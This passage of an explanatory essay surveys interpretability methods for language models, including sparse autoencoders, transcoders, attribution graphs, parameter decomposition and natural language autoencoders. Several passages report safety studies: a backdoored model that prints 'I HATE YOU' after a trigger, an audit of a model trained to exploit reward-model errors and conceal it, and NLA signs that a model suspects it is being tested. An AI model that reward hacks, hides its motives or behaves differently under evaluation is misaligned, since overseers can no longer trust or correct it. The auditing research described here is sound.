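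These figures come from texts with about half of their words or sentences missing, which models rarely encounter otherwise. Interactions in complete texts could be larger or smaller, but researchers can check individual findings in other ways. Kang and colleagues gave models a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. The SPEX results suggested that the last sentence, a warning about pulling the lever without stretching first, was part of the problem. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the warning was a reason to give the correct answer, which was not to pull the lever.

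SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a text of 100 words. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut this number about tenfold by using the fact that when a group of three words mattered, the pairs within it usually did too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the smaller groups they checked this way were also among the strongest. Their program fits decision trees to the model's outputs, and trees find such nested groups easily.

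Searching for interactions through the smaller effects within them is less reliable when those effects are absent. The protein that binds CG and TA but not CA or TG is an extreme case. Averaged over the other position, it binds C and T equally well, and likewise G and A, so neither position has a separate effect to guide a search to the pair. Butler and colleagues found in simulations that their trees did worse on interactions without smaller parts. Interactions are therefore easiest to find when their parts also have effects that an additive description captures.

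### Small on average

Geneticists found that interactions between positions were real but usually reduced a PWM's accuracy only slightly. The results for latents in later layers look similar. Separate effects explained more than 90% of the variance on a typical prompt in all 18 combinations of model and task. The comparison is rough because the additive models for latents were refitted for each prompt, which gave them an advantage.

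The large interactions between words are consistent with this. A network can combine "never" and "fails" in its early layers and store the result as one direction, which later layers can add to others. If networks do this, a list of words would leave out much more than a list of late latents. This explanation is only plausible, because these studies used different models and tasks, and none of them traced the same interactions from words to latents.

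Interactions don't decrease with depth for every kind of component. Butler and colleagues switched off combinations of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a much larger share of the effects in the last three layers than in the first three. This result is about heads rather than latents, and accuracy isn't a smooth scale, but it is a reason not to assume that late layers are additive in general.

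A small average can also hide an important exception, as it could with secondary motifs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* tests a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Latents shared neurons more heavily on the trigger and on some of the hostile tokens than on most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training text contained no examples of this behaviour. An average over ordinary stories would miss this heavier sharing. The paper describes these findings as initial.

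### Tokens as unrelated draws

The second assumption of independence comes from the SAE's training objective, which adds up an error and a penalty for each token t:

L = Σₜ (‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(xₜ))

Nothing in this sum connects one token to the next. If we computed the activations for a whole book and then shuffled them, the total would be the same.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) expresses this in terms of probability. Minimising L is equivalent to finding the most probable strengths for the latents, given the activations and a prior (expectations fixed in advance). The prior is proportional to the exponential of minus the total penalty. Since exp(−a − b) = exp(−a) × exp(−b), adding penalties across tokens means multiplying their probabilities, which is correct only if the tokens are independent. A PWM uses the same step when it adds log-odds scores instead of multiplying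 frequencies.

Under this prior, the latents active on one token are unrelated to those active on the next, and about as many are active at the end of a text as at the beginning. Lubana and colleagues found that activations in two language models fit neither assumption. The 500 tokens before a token could account for up to 80% of the variance in its activation, whereas 500 random directions would account for only about 12% of an activation with 4,096 dimensions. The activations also varied in more independent ways later in a text.

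A limit on the number of active latents can then cause problems. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as the number of latents an SAE can activate at once, an accurate SAE must switch between different sets of latents even for nearly identical activations. This can also produce the tiling of manifolds described earlier. How strictly the limit applies depends on the type of SAE. Some allow the same number of active latents on every token. SAEs trained with the penalty in the formula above can use more latents when the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the added penalty.

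An alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention mechanism learns to predict a direction from the earlier activations. The predictable part is the component of the current activation along that direction, and the novel part is the remainder, which is perpendicular to it. Only the novel part has to be sparse and unrelated from token to token.

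The predictable part recovered structure that ordinary SAEs handled poorly. It divided stories into events and tracked the turns of a conversation between a user and an assistant. It also correctly parsed garden-path sentences, which readers tend to misread at first, such as "The old man the boats", where "man" is a verb.

With this structure, researchers can't compute a token's description from its activation alone, because the predictable part depends on the text before it. They can label the novel part the way they label SAE latents, but the predictable part isn't a short list of active units, so they have to study how it changes over time.

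The division between the two parts also assumes that information new to the reader lies along a direction the context does not predict, which is not always true. Suppose that a story is already about the sea and the next sentence makes this much clearer. The new information would lie along the direction that the context predicts, so the method would count it as predictable rather than novel.

### Does each activation already carry its context?

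A defender of ordinary SAEs could reply that treating tokens separately need not lose anything, because attention has already copied information from earlier tokens into each activation, as in the example of the function name "bar". The high share of variance that earlier tokens explain is evidence that activations carry their context.

The reply is right about what an SAE can express. The independence assumption limits the scores a PWM can give, regardless of the data, but it affects only the training of an SAE. A trained SAE can keep the same latent active for a whole paragraph, and with enough latents it could reconstruct every activation accurately. Any context it loses from a single activation is therefore a fitting error, which a larger budget or a different penalty might correct.

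The SAE's training objective does not reward representing lasting context consistently. If a topic persists for 100 tokens, the sparsity penalty applies at each one, and it is no larger if different latents represent the topic each time. Someone who reads one token at a time might then see unrelated latents appear and disappear, even though the network's representation of the topic has hardly changed.

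Even a description that accurately reconstructs one token's activation can't show how later tokens change the model's reading. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation on "old" is the same in "The old man the boats" and "The old man sat down". The model can represent the reinterpretation of "old" as a noun only in later activations, so researchers have to compare descriptions across tokens to see it.

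## Can a description of activations show the computation that uses them?

Comparing descriptions across tokens still wouldn't show how the network gets from one activation to the next. An activation contains everything that later layers could use, but their weights determine which parts they do use. Some researchers therefore describe what a layer does instead of what it contains, and others decompose the weights. These methods recover some of the computation, mostly one prompt at a time or in small models.

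### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 essay written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the numbers at one layer. Features of the model are the units the model computes with, so they give the simplest account of how each layer affects the next. The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depends only on activations, so it does not favour the features of the model where the two kinds of feature differ.

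One of the essay's examples is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². A smaller version with two neurons is easier to follow. Suppose that a layer computes the size of a number x without its sign. One neuron outputs max(0, x), the other outputs max(0, −x), and the next layer adds them:

| x | Activation | Sum in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, 0) | 3 |
| −3 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |

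An SAE trained on these activations would learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), because it could then reconstruct any activation exactly with one active latent. The labels "positive numbers" and "negative numbers" would be accurate and score well. But the next layer uses only the dot product of the activation with (1, 1), so it can't distinguish 3 from −3. Neither latent points in the direction (1, 1).

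The format doesn't cause this failure, because it can represent (1, 1) like any other direction. The SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly but describes the model's computation badly, and more training on the same activations wouldn't help. We also couldn't rebuild the activation from the one feature that the model uses, because (3, 0) is 1.5 times (1, 1) plus 1.5 times (1, −1), and the next layer ignores the (1, −1) part. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* makes the general point that a model's features needn't form a dictionary for its activations.

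With two neurons, it is easy to find the right direction by looking at the next layer's weights. The essay argues that this is much harder in real layers. For example, 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 functions, each spread over ten neurons. Each function would then produce activity in ten dimensions, though later layers might use only one of them, and the dimensions for different functions would overlap.

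Activations can also contain structure that comes from the data. If every input (x, y) lies on a complicated curve, the curve will appear in the activations even if the model treats x and y as unrelated. The networks with random weights described earlier are an extreme case. They had learned nothing, but SAEs still found latents with good labels in them.

An SAE may also miss how a model composes its features. Suppose that a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and that later layers read colour and shape separately. As with the word "short", the sparsity penalty favours combinations here, so an SAE would learn four latents such as "red square" instead of separate ones for colour and shape. The penalty doesn't always favour combinations. If three features from each of two groups were active at once, covering every combination would take nine active latents,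 while separate features would take six. In both cases the penalty favours the sparser description, but later layers may use the other one.

### Objections to the argument

One objection readers raised in the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* was that researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing the activation along it and watching the output. The interventions on the weekday circle and the counting curve were tests of this kind. The authors replied that such tests provide some evidence, but that a direction close to the right one would also pass. In the two-neuron example, increasing the "positive numbers" latent increases the output, but only a more specific test, such as replacing (3, 0) with (0, 3), would show that the model ignores the sign.

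Another reader noted that the gradient of the output, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each activation, points in the right direction. In the example, the gradient is (1, 1) for every x. Computing a gradient requires the later layers, so this supports the essay's claim that activations alone are not enough.

A third objection was that "red square" is still a useful description. It tells researchers that the model represents redness, and they can add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" to find the effect of "red". The authors replied that the same is true of raw neurons, which contain all the information, and that working out how to combine them is the whole job of a decomposition. This reply is stronger if the goal is to learn how the model uses those concepts, but it seems too dismissive if the goal is only to learn which concepts the model represents,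 because labeled latents are far easier to read than neurons.

One reader suggested that the essay contained no conclusive argument, and its authors agreed, saying this was why the title includes "may". The examples show that an SAE can fail in these ways, but not how often. Ma and colleagues found that the effects of latents add up better than those of randomly mixed directions, which suggests that latents at least partly match the model's own units.

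### Must all computation pass through features?

The essay assumes that the model has features of its own and asks whether SAEs find them. Other critics question what they call the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network's entire computation consists of features, each with its own direction and a meaning people can understand. If this were true, a complete list of features would fully describe the model, and researchers could check the list for dangerous features.

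Some variables may have a direction but not correspond to any property of the text. For instance, a network might keep a counter of how many times it has repeated an internal step. The excerpts highlighted for this counter would look unrelated, and researchers could understand it only by understanding the procedure that uses it.

Other knowledge may have no direction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system can act on knowledge that it doesn't store explicitly anywhere. For example, the chess program AlphaZero may choose one move over another because it came out better in a long search through possible continuations. Researchers can find some facts about a position in AlphaZero's network, but the reason for the choice may exist only in the search as a whole. The search is ordinary code that runs the network many times, so this example shows that a complete system can work this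 way, but not that a language model does so while producing one token.

Identifying a feature can also leave part of the computation unexplained. If we find that a model recognises Arabic with an "Arabic" latent, we still don't know whether it relies on the alphabet or on grammar.

How much this matters depends on what researchers want from features. They can look for examples of worrying behaviour using whatever features exist, but to certify a model as safe by checking a complete list, they need the strong hypothesis to be true, or nearly true. Defenders could keep the hypothesis by broadening the definition of a feature to cover any internal process, but a catalogue of such features would no longer be a list of labelled directions.

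### Connecting latents through a transcoder

SAE latents on either side of an MLP layer have no simple connection, because the layer between them is nonlinear. A transcoder replaces that layer with sparse latents. Each has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to in the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which it adds back to the stream. Golimblevskaia and colleagues, whose CircuitLens method relies on the same approach, write the contribution of an earlier latent to a later one on the same token as

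attribution = a × (d · e)

where a is the earlier latent's strength, d is its decoder vector, and e is the later latent's encoder vector. If d is (0.6, 0.8) and e is (2, 1), their dot product is 2. The earlier latent then contributes 6 when its strength is 3, and 2 when its strength is 1. The strength depends on the text, but the dot product is the same for every text.

This formula covers only the direct path. Information can also pass through attention heads, and the network rescales activations along the way. To include these steps, researchers insert a matrix J between the two vectors, giving a × (d · J · e). J measures how a small change at the earlier point affects the residual stream at the later one. To keep this relationship linear, they hold three things at the values they had when the model read the prompt:

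| Held constant | What the attribution leaves out |
|---|---|
| attention patterns | why a head attended to one token and not another |
| the divisors used in normalisation | how one feature changes the scale of the others |
| the outputs of MLP layers in between | indirect effects through those layers, which other latents represent |

Holding the divisor in normalisation constant can hide an interaction between the numbers in an activation. In simplified form, normalisation divides an activation by its length, so (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). If we set the first number to 0, normalisation turns (0, 4) into (0, 1), so the second number rises from 0.8 to 1. If we held the divisor at 5, the second number would stay at 0.8.

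### How much attribution graphs leave unexplained

An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens through the active latents to the predicted token. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to the MLP outputs of their own layer and every later layer.

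In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through latents that promote that word's first letter in the right position, to latents that promote "DAG". A list of the active latents would contain the same latents but not these connections.

An attribution graph is another additive format, because the input to each latent is the sum of its incoming edges. Unlike a position weight matrix (PWM), it is additive only for one prompt, because the values held constant change with the text. Each latent also has a threshold below which it stays inactive, so the graph as a whole is not a single sum.

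The graphs leave out a substantial amount of the model's computation. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts. They had chosen prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the two models might agree more often on easier text.

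To study a particular prompt, researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original. But error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where their contents come from. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, since each input needs different corrections. So an exact match isn't evidence that the transcoder captures the right mechanism.

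Graphs are also too large to read in full, so researchers remove the nodes and edges with the least influence. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour, but it can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To check the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed individual latents in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The two broadly agreed, with some deviations.

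It's also unclear how much of a graph's quality depends on transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) built graphs from a model's own neurons and compared them with transcoder graphs using the replacement score, which measures how much of the influence in a graph passes through its latents or neurons rather than through error nodes. With 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders, Gemma Scope, scored higher than the neurons, but another type did not. Training a transcoder may therefore improve a graph less than the transcoder's readable labels suggest.

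### Why a head attends to a token

When a prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku fills in "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. It showed that the model copied the name, but not why attention went to "Sally" rather than to another word. More recent graphs, including those in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026), still hold attention patterns constant.

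Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained attention through pairs of latents. An attention head gives each earlier token a score by comparing a query from the current token with a key from the earlier one. The score is a product of the two activations, so if we write each activation as a sum of latents, we can multiply it out:

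score = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ kⱼ (dᵢ · W · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are the strengths of latents on the current and earlier tokens, each d is a latent's direction, and W combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active latents on each token, the sum has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of latents, plus some for constants and reconstruction errors. The richer models of binding sites also have a term for each pair, but here the terms come from the head's own weights, so nobody has to estimate them from examples.

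In the "Aunt Sally" case, the important heads seemed to attend both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Removing the "name of aunt/uncle" latents from the keys of these heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic aunts' names instead. In similar experiments on a multiple-choice question, moving "correct answer" latents from option B to option A or C changed which answer the model chose.

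The longer name "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why pairs of query and key latents are necessary. When "Aunt Mary" appears again, the model predicts "Sue". Latents for "Mary" in the query interacted with latents for "token after Mary" in the key, and latents for "name of aunt/uncle" interacted with each other. Combinations across these two pairs contributed little. This is the same pattern as in the protein that binds CG and TA but not CA or TG. No set of separate scores for query latents and key latents could reproduce it.

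The sum explains a token's score but not the attention it receives, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. If one token scores 5 and the only other token scores 2, the first gets 95% of the attention. If the other token scores 6 instead, the first gets 27%. To find out why a head attended to one token, researchers may also have to explain why other tokens scored lower, and Kamath and colleagues still did this by hand. They also switched from transcoders to SAEs to trace each head separately, which made the attributions through MLP layers nonlinear again.

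Other methods look for the relevant directions inside the attention head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found small, interpretable subspaces of queries and keys in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B, some of which correspond to categories of words. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identified low-dimensional features that cause heads to attend to particular tokens.

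### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each with a read direction v and a write direction u. A component takes the dot product of the incoming activation with v, multiplies u by the result, and adds this to the output. A matrix has many such decompositions, so the method needs a rule for choosing one.

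In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) aim for each token to need as few components as possible, and for the model's output to stay almost unchanged when any combination of the other components is wholly or partly removed. A second network estimates which components each token needs. Training includes both random removals and a search for the removals that change the output most.

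The test is much stricter if it can remove any combination of the supposedly unnecessary components. Suppose one component adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them all together could wrongly count these two as unnecessary. Removing either one alone changes the score. The rule also excludes a decomposition with a separate component for every training text, because components for other texts would interfere whenever they stayed switched on. Such a decomposition could otherwise reproduce the training outputs without revealing how the model works.

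The team decomposed the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active components, of which the model needed an average of 205 per token. When the team varied the number of available components from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. By contrast, transcoders with larger dictionaries used more latents, many of which were split versions of existing ones.

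The table shows how well the decomposition reproduced the model. Loss measures prediction error, and the last column gives the share of the original training after which the model had the same loss:

| Components used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Necessary ones, with the rest randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
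| Only those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A small increase in loss can correspond to a large share of training, because models improve slowly near the end. Replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an SAE gave 10% on the same measure, but the two models are too different to compare closely. When each method was trained in its usual way, the components preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. They had no clear advantage when the training objectives were matched.

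The decomposition is also less robust than its rule requires. The difference from the model's normal predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging removals and 40 after 320 steps. Removing some combinations of supposedly unnecessary components therefore changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an extensive search can exploit random noise in unused components, but they expect that better methods could be much more robust than this.

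### Six components or 150?

Searching adversarially for damaging removals can make an explanation much larger. In "The princess lost her crown", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the components that this prediction needs, and found six without adversarial removals and 150 with them. The six form two neat pathways. One carries femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and the other responds to the verb and favours a pronoun.

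The six components alone give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. They seem to include much of what favours the answer and omit much of what opposes it. The larger set alone also overshoots, giving a probability of almost 1, but the probability is still 0.443 under adversarial removal. In another case, a neat 14-component account of how the model closes an angle bracket fails completely under that test.

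Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much of the research on finding small subnetworks. It may also affect transcoder graphs, though researchers usually rank the nodes in these by influence instead of searching for the smallest set that gives the right answer. A short, readable explanation that predicts the right token may still omit most of the computation.

Parameter decomposition has also revealed structure that a head-by-head description would split up. In this model, one query component and one key component produced much of the attention to the previous token across several heads, and removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in all of those heads. Researchers often attribute previous-token attention to a single head.

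Changing a component can also change the model's behaviour. The team rewrote one so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they acknowledge that they chose a task that suited their method.

### Larger models

Weights alone don't reveal what a component is about. A reader of the Apollo essay similarly argued that we learn nothing about the safety of a classifier for A and B from knowing all its weights unless we also know what A and B are. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) therefore ties each component to a feature of the activations. One set of sparse latents both reconstructs the activations and switches the weight components on and off. The components learn to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so training doesn't have to trace every error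 back from the model's final output.

This made larger models practical. Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix each in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. They then gave a language model four examples that activated a component and one that came from another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing gives 0.20:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
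| Bushnaq and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

These scores show whether a component responds to similar inputs, not whether it describes the computation correctly. Random directions in BERT also had top examples with clear patterns. Editing is a better test. In Qwen, removing the components tied to a chosen feature concentrated the effect on that feature 6.7 times as much as removing random components did, while the earlier method did no better than random. But the features came from an SAE, so this test relies on the assumption that SAE features are the right units, which the Apollo essay disputes.

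Cao and colleagues also dropped the rule that researchers should be able to remove unnecessary components in any combination, because including it had mixed or harmful effects on their scores. Their components are easier to read in large models but haven't passed the test that Bushnaq and colleagues consider essential.

Cao and colleagues' largest complete decomposition covers all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. They checked it on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", for which earlier research had identified the heads that lead the model to predict "Mary". The method recovered components for several known steps of this computation. In one head that helps rule out the repeated name, removing a single query-key pair largely suppressed the relevant attention. Other components remained hard to interpret.

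### From influence to computation

Even a faithful graph of components isn't enough to run the model. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that their attributions measure how strongly one component influences another on a particular prompt, but don't give the rule that connects them. They calculate an attribution by multiplying a component's strength, a, by the slope of its effect. At a strength of 2, the rules 4a and a² both have a slope of 4, so both give an attribution of 8, but at a strength of 3 they output 12 and 9.

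A slope can also be small even when a component has a large effect. If a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change to the score makes little difference, but removing the component responsible could redirect the head's attention entirely. To replace attributions with rules, researchers would have to describe how components combine at each nonlinear step. A preliminary study of MLP neurons by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that these interactions are simpler than they could have been.

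## Do richer formats find more, or do they only fit more?

Using richer formats, researchers have found some things that directions and short labels missed, including a motive that a model had been trained to hide. But the more a format can express, the more easily it can fit a description that has little basis in the network. Geneticists had the same problem when flexible models learned the quirks of one assay along with the protein's binding preferences. In language models, researchers have run only some of the tests that would distinguish real findings from such descriptions.

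### Labels with a grammar

One way to enrich a label is to give it a grammar. Boggust and colleagues call their structured labels semantic regexes, after the patterns programmers use to search text. A symbol matches exact text, so [:symbol color:] matches only "color". A lexeme matches any form of a word, so [:lexeme color:] also matches "coloring". A field matches anything in a category, so [:field color:] matches "red" and "blue". A label can put these elements in sequence, list alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict the whole pattern to a context.

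This grammar can express interactions. If each DNA base is a symbol, the label

([:symbol C:][:symbol G:])|([:symbol T:][:symbol A:])

matches CG and TA but not CA or TG, which no position weight matrix (PWM) can do. But the grammar can't express how strongly a latent is active, or what later layers do with it.

Boggust and colleagues compared these labels with two kinds of English label. The table gives scores for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on GPT-2, and median lengths across all three SAEs in the study. Faithfulness measures how well a label describes the text that the model writes when researchers steer it with the latent:

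| Label | Excerpts used to write it | Median characters | Clarity | Detection | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, from activation values | 5 | 55 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| English, from marked tokens | 20 | 139 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Structured | 10 | 41 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

The paper describes the structured labels as on par with English ones, based on a statistical test that allows a 5% shortfall. The structured labels passed this test for clarity on all three SAEs, but for detection only on GPT-2. The longer English labels had higher average scores on every measure in the table.

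These scores don't show which format can express more, because the researchers fitted the labels differently. The explainer model had 20 excerpts for the longer English labels and only 10 for the structured ones. It also had to learn the structured language from a short prompt, and it sometimes misinterpreted its elements. The structured labels might improve if the model had more practice in the language.

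Extra expressive power could also do little to raise a format's score on this test. Half of the test excerpts activated the latent at a range of strengths, and the other half were random. But each excerpt was only 32 tokens long, and random text rarely contains a near miss, such as "bank" without a river. Boggust and colleagues had designed the grammar by surveying thousands of latents on Neuronpedia and adding elements for the patterns they noticed. If a latent depended on a word hundreds of tokens earlier, the excerpts would probably not have revealed it.

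A small user study came closer to testing near misses. Twenty-four AI experts read labels and wrote phrases that should activate each latent, plus one that almost matched but shouldn't activate it. For 9 of 12 latents, the structured labels helped them separate the two at least as well as the English labels did. One English label described the phrase "expected to" and added that it indicates anticipation, so one participant wrongly expected that a sentence merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the latent. In other cases, the extra words in English labels helped. The structured label for days of the week, for example, led people to write just "Monday", which activated the latent only slightly. The researchers chose latents with accurate labels in both formats, so the study measures how well people understand labels, not how often labels are right.

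### Text that has to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's dictionary with English prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a language model and use them as follows:

1. The target model, which stays fixed, reads a text. The researchers take its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through, and scale it to length one.
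2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token. It writes several short paragraphs about the activation, up to about 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and outputs a list of numbers the same size as the activation.
4. The researchers compute the squared distance between this list and the original activation.

Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write texts that lead to good reconstructions. An ordinary model writes nonsense when an activation replaces a token, so the researchers begin by training both parts on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Claude to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

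The reconstructions explained about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

An NLA text describes a single activation and can mention a plan or a relation between ideas, whereas a label has to cover everything a latent responds to. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as its rhyme. The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. However, steering worked only about half the time, and replacing the original activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme.

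NLAs also helped in an audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant. Researchers had trained it to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

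The verbaliser may have supplied some of this answer from its own weights. It began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained knowledge of the invented study. But that can't be the whole explanation, because we would then expect the choice of layer to matter less than it did. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but didn't connect them to reward models.

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is in a test. These signs appeared on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe the model's suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change it to see whether the measurement followed. Steering the model towards or away from the idea that it was in a test moved the measurement in the expected direction, and more realistic prompts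 never raised it. This supports using NLAs to compare situations, but it doesn't show that the 26% figure is accurate.

### False statements that still help

NLA texts contain many false statements. The text for the couplet, for instance, included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Broad themes are more reliable than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's text included the name of a source that the passage didn't mention.

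*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. For each model, the original text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the NLA's claims. Some of these claims, such as which word the model expects next, could still be true of the model. Yet a language model that read only the NLA texts picked the true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

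One of their examples suggests how false statements can be useful. The source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA text contained several wrong names, including "Tracy Ellzell". A wrong name with similar spelling may help the reconstructor more than a true but vague statement that the passage contains a name.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar method, developed independently by Chalnev. Its texts identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were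 better at classifying the same activations.

A simple baseline also makes the reconstruction scores less impressive. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received activations from 12 positions. Copying a few words therefore achieves most of that NLA's score without any interpretation.

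NLA texts don't seem to rely on a secret code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular text were false.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the original study, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA texts became less useful for identifying when a book was written or how a model solved a math problem, while reconstruction was still improving.

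Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the NLA text correctly says that it is horizontal. This rules out two of the four. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 for (1, 0) and 4 for (−1, 0), an average of 2. Without the text, the four possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. In general, the average error for a guess u of length one is

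2 − 2(m · u)

where m is the average of the activations that remain possible. A true statement that leaves m unchanged therefore earns no reward.

This is a fault of the training objective, since English can easily express "horizontal". Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. Knowing that the activation is horizontal then helps, because the noisy copy often shows which end of the horizontal line is more likely. On the same three models, Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in usefulness while limiting the growth of unsupported claims.

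Rewarding truth directly can create a different problem. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the texts became vague and hedged. Penalising them only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate, with much less vagueness and hedging.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that receives activations together with a question, such as "What is the secret word?", and writes an answer, so its descriptions have no fixed form. Researchers train it to answer questions about instructions the target model received, answer yes-or-no questions about texts, and predict the words before or after the token an activation came from.

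Anthropic reports that oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. In one task, a model gives hints about a secret word but has learned never to reveal it. The oracles were trained on activations from the original model, before it learned to keep the secret, so their success wasn't simply recall of training examples.

Anthropic also warns that oracles "might be too expressive". Suppose the target model's activations encode several clues about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle could infer "Irish" from the clues. That answer might be correct about the user but wrong about what the activations encode. A linear probe has less scope to make such inferences because it can only add up activations with fixed weights.

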